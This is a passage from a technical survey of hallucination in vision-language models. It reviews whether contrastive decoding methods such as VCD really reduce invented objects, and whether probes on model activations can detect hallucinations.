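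The wording of the question can affect accuracy more than the choice of method. With M3ID's prompt, "Is a object present in the image?", Ren and colleagues list an average accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B of 64.9% with ordinary decoding, 70.3% with M3ID and 86.7% with NoLan. In a comparison that followed another method's settings, NoLan raised the same model's accuracy only from 81.4% to 85.5%. The gain fell from about 22 points to about 4, mainly because the baseline was much higher.

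The evidence from longer answers is more limited. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 image-question pairs, NoLan reduced LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 76% to 68%, a difference of about eight answers. With the fixed weight, the rate fell by only one percentage point. The model's score on MM-Vet, which tests a wider range of skills with open-ended questions, rose from 31.1 to 33.3.

The second run slows all these methods down. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Ren and colleagues measured 0.46 seconds per token with ordinary decoding, 0.75 with VCD and 0.61 to 0.63 with NoLan. NoLan is faster than VCD because its second run has no image tokens. It also needed almost no additional memory, whereas VCD raised memory use from 13.6 to 15.1 gigabytes. For captions, Yin and colleagues found a larger slowdown with VCD, from 0.46 to 1.09 seconds per image. Hiding prominent areas adds one pass through DINO for each image,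 but the result can be reused for every later question about that image.

Contrastive decoding also requires the logits from both runs. Developers can apply it to an open model such as LLaVA, but users of a proprietary service that returns only text cannot.

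## The case that contrastive decoding gains come from something else

Subtracting the noised run's scores helps the true word only if noise lowers its logit more than the false word's. In the earlier example, noise lowered the logit for "plate" by 2.0 and the logit for "fork" by only 0.2. If noise instead lowered "fork" from 3.2 to 0.8, then with an α of 1, "plate" would still have a VCD score of 5.0, but "fork" would score 2 × 3.2 − 0.8 = 5.6. The false word's lead would grow from 0.2 to 0.6, raising its probability against "plate" from about 55% to 65%.

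Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) can fail to remove a false word when that word also depends on the image, for example if the model expects a fork because it has recognised the plate. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) describes a case in which LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answered that a picture contained four uncut fruits. As the researchers added more noise to the picture, the model's answer fell to three, then two, then none. The noise weakened the hallucination instead of isolating it, and with VCD the model still answered four.

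### More "Yes" answers

On POPE, the noised run mostly favours "No", whereas Leng and colleagues expected it to favour objects that usually fit the scene. With greedy decoding, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" to 39.2% of the random MSCOCO questions with the true images and to 28.2% with the noised ones. Yin and colleagues explain that the model fails to detect objects in a noisy picture, so it answers "No". Subtracting the noised run therefore pushes the final answer towards "Yes".

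The effect on accuracy depends on whether the model initially leaned toward "Yes" or "No". The last column of the table gives the share of questions about absent objects that the model answers with "Yes". Because these make up half of all questions, this share equals the overall "Yes" rate minus the accuracy plus 50 percentage points.

| Questions | Decoding | Accuracy | "Yes" rate | Absent objects answered "Yes" |
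|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 2.1% |
| MSCOCO, random | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 7.8% |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 23.1% |
| GQA, adversarial | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 35.3% |

On the MSCOCO questions, LLaVA had missed many objects that were present, so the extra "Yes" answers corrected more errors than they caused, and accuracy rose by 1.5 points even though hallucinations more than tripled. On the GQA questions, LLaVA already said "Yes" too often, and VCD made it less accurate. By the same calculation, VCD increased false "Yes" answers for LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen-VL-7B on all three versions of the MSCOCO questions.

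Yin and colleagues also tried two sham methods without a contrastive branch. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. On the random MSCOCO questions, these reached 87.6% and 89.6% accuracy with LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 88.6% for VCD. On the adversarial questions, they reached 83.7% and 83.6%, about the same as greedy decoding, while VCD fell to 81.9%. Pushing the model towards "Yes" is therefore enough to produce gains like VCD's. These results don't rule out other effects of VCD, because two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

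### Sampling that turns into greedy decoding

The original VCD experiments compared VCD with ordinary sampling, and VCD's plausibility constraint makes sampling less random. That may explain why InstructBLIP gave fewer false "Yes" answers with VCD, a result that otherwise seems to contradict this account.

Yin and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether an image contains a cell phone. LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned a probability of 91.2% to the correct answer, "No", and 8.8% to "Yes", so ordinary sampling would produce the wrong answer about once in eleven attempts. With β set to 0.1, a token needs a probability of at least 9.12% to pass the constraint. "Yes" falls just short, so the model always answers "No", as it would with greedy decoding, even without the noised image.

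To measure this effect, the researchers added the constraint to ordinary sampling without the subtraction. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the MSCOCO questions.

| Decoding | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 83.6% | 82.4% | 80.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint | 85.4% | 84.1% | 81.8% |
| Sampling with VCD and the constraint | 87.8% | 85.8% | 81.1% |
| Greedy | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |

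On the random questions, the constraint accounts for 1.8 of VCD's 4.2-point gain, so Yin and colleagues' claim that it explains nearly all of VCD's gains is too strong there. The other 2.4 points came with a rise in the "Yes" rate from 39.8% to 46.4%. On the adversarial questions, though, the constraint did better alone than with the subtraction. VCD beat greedy decoding only on the random questions, by 0.7 points.

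*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger deficit for VCD. With LLaVA-1.5-7B on the random questions, VCD reached 81.8%, compared with 82.9% for sampling and 86.7% for beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable.

### Whether the correction depends on the error

A method that corrects hallucinations should treat a false "Yes" differently from a correct one. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 9,000 POPE questions about MSCOCO images. With greedy decoding, the model answered "Yes" correctly for 3,453 objects and wrongly for 257. For each of these answers, they calculated the contrastive shift in the lead of "Yes" over "No":

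Δ = [z(Yes) − z(No)] − [z′(Yes) − z′(No)]

Here z and z′ are the logits from the VCD formula, and a negative Δ pushes the answer towards "No". If VCD targeted hallucinations, Δ would be clearly lower for the 257 false answers than for the correct ones.

The researchers measured the separation with the area under the curve (AUC, called AUROC in Zhou's excavator experiment), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination receives a stronger push towards "No" than a randomly chosen correct "Yes". VCD scored 0.523 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.55), barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. It pushed 96.5% of the hallucinations further towards "Yes", and its average shift was +3.32 for hallucinations and +3.60 for correct answers.

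Bendre and colleagues checked the test's sensitivity, because an insensitive test could also have produced a result so close to chance. They built an artificial shift from a linear probe that predicted whether the object was present, and the test gave it an AUC of 0.885. They also added a small selective component to VCD's real shifts and increased it until the test detected it. The test did so at 0.15 log-odds, about a twenty-fourth of the average size of VCD's shifts.

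In a further control, they replaced the individual shifts with a single constant, which raised the score of "Yes" by the same amount whatever the image showed. The best constant reached 86.86% accuracy, against 85.49% for greedy decoding and 85.04% for VCD. They chose that constant on the same questions they used to score it, which gives it a slight advantage. But when they used VCD's own average shift, 1.23, as the constant, accuracy was still 86.48%, 1.4 points higher than VCD with its individual shifts.

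Bendre and colleagues report averages that put VCD's shift towards "Yes" at about +3.6 when the model had answered "Yes" and +1.23 over all questions, so it must have averaged about −0.4 when the model had answered "No". VCD therefore tended to reinforce the answer the model was already giving, which suggests that the shift was not the uniform push towards "Yes" that they describe. It still turned enough "No" answers into "Yes" to raise the "Yes" rate from 41.2% to 48.2%. The shift varies with the model's answer, but it gives almost no information about whether a "Yes" is wrong.

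### Why the visual evidence cancels

The model contains the information needed for a better correction. Using linear probes on each layer, Bendre and colleagues could tell whether the object was present with an AUC of 0.958 by layer 8 of 32. They also used the logit lens to measure VCD's shift on hallucinated answers. The shift averaged only 0.19 up to layer 12 and peaked at 17.88 in layer 19, and later layers removed most of it. They don't treat the delay as decisive, because information that enters at layer 19 can still affect the output.

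The proposed explanation for the weak separation is that much of the information about the object survives in the contrastive branch, which uses a noised image. Suppose the presence of a chair adds 3 to the lead of "Yes" over "No" with the true image and 2 with the noised one. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only 1 of the chair's contribution, and it would leave nothing if the noised image still added the full 3.

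This argument works well for instruction contrastive decoding (ICD), which leaves the image intact. A probe detected the object from ICD's contrastive branch with an AUC of 0.940, as well as it did from the ordinary run. ICD's average shifts were −0.17 for hallucinations and −0.06 for correct answers, which are tiny compared with the median lead of 3.16 for "Yes".

Cancellation explains VCD less completely. The same kind of probe reached only 0.777 on the noised run, so the noise destroyed a lot of information, and some of the difference should have survived the subtraction. Perhaps the noise also removed support for the false answers. Noise can hide a shadow that looks like a chair as thoroughly as it hides a real chair, in which case both answers receive a similar shift. The averages of 3.32 and 3.60 fit this explanation, although the experiment did not test it directly.

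*YARD* (2026), which proposes a different kind of contrastive branch, also reports that noised images retain too much of the picture. Its stress test subtracted the degraded run's scores directly, without the extra weight that VCD gives to the true image. Noising the image increased hallucinations more than the other ways of degrading the input did. *YARD* concludes that the remaining visual content contaminates the branch, so the subtraction penalises correct words too.

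Bendre and colleagues ran the layer analysis on only one 7-billion-parameter model and one set of yes-or-no questions, because they had to store activations from every layer for two runs per question. They did not establish whether larger models behave the same way.

### Greedy decoding and random noise in captions

Bendre and colleagues compared the methods on captioning by asking each of three models to describe 500 MSCOCO images in detail. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one object not in the image. The contrastive methods used sampling and the plausibility constraint.

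| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-introspective decoding (SID) | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding produced the fewest captions with errors on every model. On Qwen2.5-VL, VCD appears to help when compared only with sampling, but the constraint alone helped about three times as much.

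They then replaced VCD's adjustments with random numbers with the same average and spread. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, this reduced the share of captions with a false object from 57.2% to 51.4%, and the share of object mentions that were false from 17.4% to 14.1%. Random numbers contain no information about the picture, so the low rate probably comes from the constraint. For SID, the random replacement made no real difference (51.5% against 51.8%).

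In this experiment, the contrastive methods used sampling while the best baseline, greedy decoding, did not, so sampling rather than the subtraction could explain part of the gap. Yin and colleagues made a more direct comparison by using greedy decoding throughout. The share of captions with a false object rose from 21.6% to 25.4% with VCD and to 24.9% with SID. Scores also fell on MME and two other tests of open-ended answers. Yin and colleagues reported much lower hallucination rates than Bendre and colleagues, who allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens, but in both papers greedy decoding without contrast performed best.

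Bendre and colleagues also make a weaker argument, based on their finding that contrastive methods raised the scores of most hallucinated objects in the captions. With VCD on LLaVA-1.5-7B, scores rose for 66.5% of hallucinated objects and 61.1% of real ones. But the effect of a boost depends on how much competing words are boosted, and boosted words are more likely to end up in the caption in the first place.

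Their figures for the ten most probable candidates at each step avoid the second problem. For VCD on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average adjustment was 0.061 for real objects and 0.016 for hallucinated ones, a difference of only 0.045. For SID, the average adjustment was higher for real objects than for hallucinated ones by 0.70 with LLaVA, 0.34 with Qwen2.5-VL and 0.66 with InternVL3. SID's contrast therefore favours real objects on average, even though its captions were no better than those from greedy decoding.

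Zhao and colleagues also found a weak signal when they used the image's effect on each token's log-probability to predict which words in LLaVA's captions were hallucinated. They measured this effect by subtracting the token's log-probability with a blanked image from its log-probability with the true one. The AUC was 0.588 on 50 images. Hallucinations made up 1.60% of the tokens with the lowest scores and 0.43% of those near the top, so the score is related to hallucination but far too weakly to identify individual errors.

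### Comparing true and false candidates directly

Chen and colleagues designed the *CONCOR* benchmark to measure the contrast itself. They agree that the plausibility constraint and a tendency to answer "Yes" can inflate scores, but they argue that a failure of VCD is no reason to dismiss every contrastive method.

Chen and colleagues wrote a multiple-choice question for each of 2,000 MSCOCO images, with one object that is present and four that are not. The false options range from objects that often appear in such scenes to ones that almost never do. They recorded the scores for the answer letters before any constraint was applied and calculated a contrastive grounding margin, which is the contrastive shift of the true option minus the average shift of the false ones. With only "plate" and "fork" as options, the margin is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 in the original example and 2.0 − 2.4 = −0.4 in the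 one where VCD fails. A positive margin means that the contrast favours the true option over the false ones, on average.

Besides VCD, ICD and SID, they tested Attentional Vision Calibration (AvisC), which Woo, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (2024). Its contrastive branch keeps only the image tokens that receive unusually high attention and sets the rest to zero. Woo and colleagues call these high-attention tokens "blind tokens" because removing them hardly changed the model's answers, whereas removing the others often left "Yes" and "No" about equally likely. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each method's margin was positive.

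| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InstructBLIP-7B | InstructBLIP-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 41.6 | 60.8 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| ICD | 93.6 | 83.3 | 42.4 | 5.6 |
| SID | 74.7 | 97.0 | 75.1 | 88.3 |
| AvisC | 98.3 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 92.0 |

The results clearly differ by method. VCD favoured the false options more often than the true one on three of the four models, and its accuracy was below the baseline on all four. On InstructBLIP-7B, the model with the best evidence for VCD in the original paper, accuracy fell from 47.2% to 41.2%. ICD's contrast reliably favoured the true option on LLaVA but almost always favoured the false ones on InstructBLIP-13B. Chen and colleagues describe the main patterns as consistent across models, which is much truer of AvisC and SID than of ICD.

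A method can favour the correct answer on average and still cause errors. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, SID corrected 288 answers but made 81 correct ones wrong. AvisC corrected 255 and made 15 wrong, ICD corrected 135 and made 8 wrong, and VCD corrected 62 and made 100 wrong. Raising α from 1 to 3 increased accuracy from 83.1% to 87.2% for AvisC and from 77.5% to 83.2% for ICD. It reduced accuracy from 81.5% to 77.2% for SID and from 69.2% to 63.3% for VCD, because a stronger contrast also amplifies changes in the wrong direction.

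AvisC also improved LLaVA's results on POPE, raising the share of present objects that the model said were present from 74.36% to 76.02% and lowering the share of absent objects that it said were present from 8.11% to 7.04%. VCD raised both shares, to 76.64% and 10.36%. A lower threshold for "Yes" would also raise both, so it could explain VCD's result but not AvisC's.

### Whether AvisC corrects errors or sharpens scores

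Sharper scores could produce the same result. Suppose AvisC's contrastive branch gives "Yes" and "No" equal logits, as Woo and colleagues often observed after removing the non-blind tokens. With an α of 1, the formula then doubles the difference between the original logits. This would raise a 70% probability to about 84%, or to about 95% with the α of 2.5 that Woo and colleagues used for LLaVA-1.5. Greedy decoding would still choose the same answer, but sampling would make fewer mistakes.

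Chen and colleagues used sampling for both the baseline and the contrastive methods, and they report no greedy baseline. Bendre and colleagues' counts provide a rough one, since they used the same model and the same 9,000 POPE questions. With greedy decoding and no contrast, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes for 3,453 of the 4,500 present objects (76.7%) and 257 of the 4,500 absent ones (5.7%). Both rates are better than those of AvisC, a contrastive method, which were 76.02% and 7.04%. The two teams may have set up the model differently, so the comparison is not controlled, but it leaves little reason to attribute the improvement to the contrast.

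The contrastive grounding margin has a similar weakness, although it does not depend on sampling. Suppose the true option has a logit of 3.0 and the four false options have logits of 3.5, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5. If the contrastive branch gives all five options the same score, the margin is 3.0 minus the false options' mean of 1.5, or 1.5, which counts as a correction in the right direction. But the contrast has widened the top false option's lead over the true one from 0.5 to 1.0, making the error harder to reverse. Comparing the true option only with the highest-scoring false option would reveal this.

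It is also odd that AvisC and SID both favour true options, because AvisC's contrastive branch keeps the image tokens that receive the most attention and SID's keeps those that receive the least. If each method worked by isolating the source of hallucinations, the two results would imply different sources. A simpler possibility is that both branches weaken the visual evidence and make the model less certain, so subtracting their outputs strengthens the model's preference for whatever the full image already supported.

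Woo and colleagues' results do not settle the question. AvisC raised accuracy on the random MSCOCO questions by 6.5 points for one of the two models tested, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, and by 3.5 for the other, with sampling throughout. On MME's hallucination questions, AvisC raised the total score from 442 to 474 for InstructBLIP and from 509 to 528 for LLaVA-1.5, but scores typically varied by 20 to 32 points between repeated runs. Counting scores fell for both models.

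AvisC's advantage also disappears in captioning. In Chen and colleagues' tests on AMBER, 48.0% of AvisC's captions contained a hallucination, compared with 46.4% for ordinary sampling, 40.2% for ICD and 39.0% for SID. They attribute these differences partly to how each method changes the text before an object. When LLaVA continued captions begun by AvisC, without using contrastive decoding itself, its hallucination rate was 23.3%, compared with 21.3% when it continued ordinary captions.

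Surrounding text can also affect the score. Chen and colleagues had LLaVA continue 120 captions after either a neutral passage or one full of colours and adjectives. Neither passage named any new objects. The share of continuations with a false object was 20.0% after the neutral passage and 31.7% after the descriptive one. But the continuations after the descriptive passage also mentioned more objects (195, compared with 135 after the neutral one), and the share of mentions that were false was nearly the same (24.1%, compared with 23.7%).

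### Controls for a new method

The critics' case is strong for VCD on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Greedy decoding, the constraint and a constant shift account for the gains, and *CONCOR* found no consistent preference for true objects. Chen and colleagues have shown that this conclusion need not apply to other contrastive methods, but they haven't shown that any of those methods reduces hallucination more than greedy decoding does.

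Most of the controls below come from the experiments of Yin, Bendre and their colleagues. The last follows from the problem with AvisC.

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Use greedy decoding with and without the method | The gain comes from less random sampling |
| Apply the plausibility constraint without the subtraction | The gain comes from discarding improbable tokens |
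| Add one constant to every "Yes" score, chosen on separate questions | The gain comes from a lower threshold for "Yes" |
| Replace the adjustments with random numbers of similar size | The content of the adjustments does not matter |
| If the method uses sampling, multiply the original logits by 1 + α | The gain comes from sharper scores |

Newer papers are already making greedy comparisons. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) applies every method it tests, including VCD, on top of greedy decoding. Its own method, which adjusts attention, reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a false object from 47.9% to 24.2%, so a method can greatly reduce hallucination even against a greedy baseline.

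On yes-or-no questions, researchers should also report false "Yes" answers separately from missed objects. They should count how many correct answers a method changes to wrong ones, as Yin and colleagues recommend. For captions, they need to report both the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated and the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions, as AMBER does.

Better contrastive branches may still be possible. *Breaking the Illusion* (2026) hides only the small regions that receive attention across many layers, which leaves most of the picture and its useful context visible. This could help when the true word depends on the hidden region and the false one does not. But in a picture of a plate without a fork, the hidden region might be the plate itself, and hiding it could lower the score of "fork" as much as the score of "plate".

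## Whether the model keeps an internal trace of what it saw

Contrastive decoding compares the outputs of two runs. Other researchers search the activations of a single run for a trace that distinguishes real objects from hallucinated ones, even when the model's answer does not. One reason to expect such a trace is that Bendre and colleagues' probes detected whether an object was present by the eighth of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32 layers. If the trace is reliable, then when a model mentions a fork while describing a picture of a plate of broccoli, researchers may still be able to tell from its activations that the picture contains no fork.

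A researcher may be able to read a pattern in the activations that has no effect on what the model writes. An object's presence in the image doesn't show that the model named it because it saw it, since the model may have guessed correctly. A probe can also be accurate overall but miss most of the model's errors. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, a probe that agrees with all 900 correct answers and 60 of the 100 wrong ones is 94% accurate, but it catches only 40% of the errors.

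### Predicting errors before the answer

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) tried to predict hallucinations before a model wrote its first token. They gave eight open models 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, including POPE and AMBER. GPT-4 labelled each answer as hallucinated or not by comparing it with a reference answer, and agreed with human annotators on 97% of a sample of 200. The researchers then trained small neural networks to predict these labels from the models' activations.

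They read the average output of the vision encoder, the language model's final-layer activation at the last image token, and its activation at the last token of the question. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Model | Encoder output | Last image token | Last question token, first layer | Last question token, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
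| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Phi-4 5.6B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The last question token best predicted hallucination in every model except FastVLM. Kogilathota and colleagues conclude that the risk of hallucination is easiest to detect once the model has combined the image with the question.

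However, the output head uses the final layer at this same position to choose the first word of the answer. About two-thirds of the questions require a yes or no, so their answers are nearly decided by then, and the detector may be measuring the margin between "Yes" and "No". The probability the model gives its own answer would be a useful baseline and is available from the same run.

The wording of the question probably helps the detector too. For Qwen2.5-VL, Llama and Phi-4, the AUROC is already 0.86 at the first layer, where the model has had little opportunity to move information from the image to this position. The models answered 46.9% of questions about video and the order of events wrongly, but only 6.9% of those about reading text, so a detector could beat chance by recognising the type of question. Question type cannot be the whole explanation, because the average AUROC was still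 0.859 among questions about recognising objects and visual illusions. But the researchers balanced their training and test sets by type of error, not by picture, so questions about the same picture could appear in both.

These labels also count many errors besides invented objects as hallucinations, such as arithmetic mistakes and wrong names for celebrities. The average AUROC was 0.878 for questions about objects and 0.804 for questions about attributes, but the paper's tables disagree about which category is which, so the two figures may be swapped. *HALP* therefore provides good evidence that researchers can predict wrong answers from activations, but much less evidence that the activations record what was in the picture.

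### Objects that the model affirms twice

In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) had models describe an image, then showed them the image again without the caption and asked about each object they had mentioned, for example "Is there a bowl in this image?" LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" for 44% to 62% of the objects they had hallucinated. The probability of "yes" separated real objects from hallucinated ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95.

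This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the model itself uses the information to answer correctly. But it comes from a second look at the image, so it does not show that a trace existed while the model was writing the caption. The caption text also seems to have little effect on the judgement, since the AUROC fell by at most 0.027 when Wang and Lai put the caption back before the question.

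The models answered "yes" when asked whether the objects in the other 38% to 56% of their hallucinations were present. To test whether the activations could identify these hallucinations, Wang and Lai grouped LLaVA's object mentions by the probability of "yes", so that an invented bowl and a real cup in the same group had similar probabilities. Within the groups, the model's self-report separated real from hallucinated objects with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.77. Adding the activations recorded when the model began to write the object's name raised this to 0.65 to 0.86.

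Here the trace helps detect the model's own errors, including hallucinations that the model repeats when asked. Across four models and two datasets, a detector that used only the activations placed 68% to 82% of these repeated hallucinations among the 35% of mentions it rated riskiest, compared with 17% to 29% of the real objects that the model affirmed.

The detector is a linear probe that Wang and Lai trained without human labels. They ranked mentions by four signals, treated the riskiest 12.5% as hallucinated and the safest 50% as real, and trained the probe on those. The signals are:

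- how little the activation for the word changes when a grey image replaces the picture
- how unusual the activation is compared with those for earlier objects
- how far the activations have drifted from those of the image during the caption
- how uncertain the model is about the next word, according to the logit lens at a late layer

The probe worked best 40% to 60% of the way through each model, which is around layers 13 to 19 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. At the chosen layers, it reached 90% to 94% of the performance of a probe that had human labels.

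The first signal comes closest to measuring the source of a word. If *h* is the activation with the picture and *h*° the activation with the grey image, the signal is

S = 1 − cos(h, h°)

where cos is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. An S close to 0 suggests that the word owes little to the picture. But a correct guess would also have a low S, and a spoon that the model mistakes for a fork could have a high one. Wang and Lai evaluate their probe by whether the object is present, so they would count the guess as real and the fork as hallucinated. Measuring S also requires a second run with the grey image, which the model does not perform when it writes a caption.

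The practical gain over asking the model is small. Adding the activations raised the overall AUROC by 0.008 to 0.023. With the same number of refused mentions, the four models together let through 22 fewer hallucinations on MSCOCO (95% confidence interval 6 to 39) and 8 fewer on AMBER, though the AMBER difference could be due to chance. Wang and Lai also chose the layers using the same images on which they report the results for grouped mentions, which may make those results look slightly better than they would on new images.

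### Detectors that read a finished answer

SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 competition, asked teams to mark the exact characters in a model's answer that the image did not support. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä et al., 2026) compared probes on Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B with five vision-language models acting as judges. One measure was the number of characters marked by both the detector and the human annotators, divided by the number marked by either. If each marked 10 characters and 5 were the same, the score would be 5/15, or 0.33.

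On English answers, the best probe scored 0.381, the individual judges scored 0.323 to 0.373, and a committee of all five judges scored 0.393. The committee was further ahead at predicting the share of annotators who would mark each character, with a correlation of 0.459 to the best probe's 0.410. The scores are low partly because the three annotators often disagreed. Most of the characters marked as hallucinated were marked by only one of them.

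These probes do not show that a model has a trace while it is writing, because Ehsan and colleagues recorded Qwen's activations while it checked a finished answer. They put the answer into the prompt and instructed the model to look for hallucinations. *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) goes further by giving Gemma-4-12B the answer twice. Because the model reads from left to right, it cannot use later words when it processes the first copy, but it has already processed the whole answer when it reaches the second.

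Ehsan and colleagues' probes performed considerably better when they were also given the activations at the image tokens, which suggests that the probes used some visual information. But the researchers say it is unclear whether the probes reveal how hallucinations arise or only respond to features of the language.

Chen (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, found that some detectors use a word's position as a shortcut. False objects tend to come late in a caption, so position alone can produce a respectable score. If 5 of 100 objects are false in the first half of some captions and 20 of 100 in the second, a detector that uses only which half an object comes from would have an AUROC of about 0.67. Detectors that relied on position were less sensitive to the image and less robust when hallucinations came early. Chen also found that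 strong results often depend on detecting hallucinations driven by language, so a detector that scores well could still miss errors that begin in the vision encoder.

### Readings at the image and in the answer

If the language model adds a fork that the encoder never registered, a probe should find the fork as the model writes the caption but not at the image tokens. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, distinguish two such internal beliefs. The image-based belief about which objects the picture contains stays fixed because the image tokens come before the text, while the response-based belief can change with every word. They propose that after writing "knife", for example, a model may come to represent a fork that is not there.

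To look for incorrect beliefs, Tan and colleagues had LLaVA describe MSCOCO images and trained a linear probe on activations from every layer. At each token, the probe estimated the probability of every object category. One photograph of a skateboarder contained no bench, but LLaVA mentioned two. The probe gave "bench" a high probability at some of the image tokens and again around the word "benches". They suggest that the hallucination may have begun when the model processed the image.

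Both readings agree in this example, and both are wrong. Tan and colleagues do not measure how often the two readings differ, or whether LLaVA follows the image or the text when they do. The probe cannot show that the model saw a bench. Its training labels were the objects LLaVA mentioned, whether or not they were in the image, so it learned to predict what LLaVA would say. If LLaVA often mentions benches when it describes skate parks, the probe could learn to respond to a ramp. A reading at an image token doesn't rule out a language prior either, because image tokens also pass through the language model's layers.

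Wang and Lai's drift signal offers an indirect measure of divergence across many captions. For each image, they find the six main directions along which its image-token activations vary. They then calculate what share of another activation lies along those directions:

v(h) = ‖Bᵀh‖² / ‖h‖²

Here B contains the six directions. The drift is the value of v just before the caption begins minus its value just before the object word. If v falls from 0.30 before the caption to 0.18 before "fork", the drift is 0.12. Greater drift predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.72 in LLaVA-1.5-7B but only 0.51 in Qwen3-VL-8B, hardly better than chance. How unusual the activation was predicted hallucination better in Qwen (0.71) than in LLaVA (0.53). Drift away from the image may therefore be a sign of hallucination in one model but not in another.

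### Whether seen and mentioned objects share a format

A system needs a reality monitor only if it represents perceived and self-generated content similarly. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) examined how far LLaVA-NeXT-7B uses the same format for images and text. They trained linear probes to identify the main object in a picture from the average activation of its image tokens. The probes performed about as well as classifiers built on vision networks.

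To find out whether the model uses this information, they tested whether changing the activations changed the output. To make the model describe a pizza when it was shown a chicken, they calculated

d = mean activation for pizzas − mean activation for chickens

and added a multiple of d to every image token of the chicken picture. This is called activation steering. A moderate amount turned the live chicken into a roasted one in the description, and a larger amount turned it into a pizza with sauce and cheese. The rest of the picture still affected the result. When they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards pizza, the model described an outdoor picnic.

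Steering had the strongest effect in the earlier layers. Setting all the image tokens to zero after layer 12 had almost no effect on the coherence of the descriptions, and Rajaram and colleagues infer that the model has moved the visual information to the text tokens by then. But coherence is a weak test of this, because a description can be coherent without matching the image.

They then tried to steer the image tokens with directions taken from text, either the output head's vectors for the words or the activations the words produced in the language model. Neither worked better than a random direction. This suggests that LLaVA-NeXT doesn't represent a pictured pizza in the same way as the word "pizza", at least at the stage when it still uses the image tokens.

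The model's formats for images and text become more alike in deeper layers. Rajaram and colleagues broke down the activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Human raters judged whether features responded to the same thing in pictures and in text, such as boots and the word "boots", and the share that did increased with depth. Directions from text may have failed to steer the model because the shared format appears only after the model has stopped using the image tokens.

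Rajaram and colleagues compared pictures with ordinary text, so their results don't show how the model represents an object it hallucinates. The bench example from Tan and colleagues hints at a shared format, since a probe with a single set of weights detected the bench both at the image tokens and in the answer, but one example is not enough to establish this.

The table applies the distinctions from the start of the section to five of these studies.

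| Study | What the detector or probe predicts | Tested on the model's own errors? | Evidence that the model uses the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kogilathota and colleagues | Wrong answers of any kind | Yes | None |
| Wang and Lai | Whether a mentioned object is present | Yes, including errors the model repeats when asked | Yes when asked about the object; none while writing |
| Ehsan and colleagues | Text that annotators marked as unsupported | No, the model reads supplied answers | None |
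| Tan and colleagues | Objects that LLaVA mentions, real or not | One example | None from the probe |
| Rajaram and colleagues | The main object in the picture | No | Steering changes the description |

None of the studies trained a detector to predict the source of a word. That would require labels showing which correct words the model based on visual evidence and which it guessed, but the benchmarks record only whether the object is in the image.

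### Acting on the trace

Rajaram and colleagues used steering to create hallucinations, but others use it to prevent them. According to Wang and Lai, published methods that steer activations reduce the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's long captions that contain a false object by 13% to 67%. The largest reduction, from 57.6% to 18.8%, comes from a method called CAS. Their comparison gives no F1 score for CAS, so it does not show how many real objects the captions also stopped mentioning.

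Strong interventions can remove real objects from captions along with false ones. At a mild setting, PAI, which amplifies attention to the image, reduced the share of captions with a false object from 46.2% to 42.4%, with an F1 score of 76.9. At a stronger setting, the share fell to 7.8%, but F1 dropped to 62.6.

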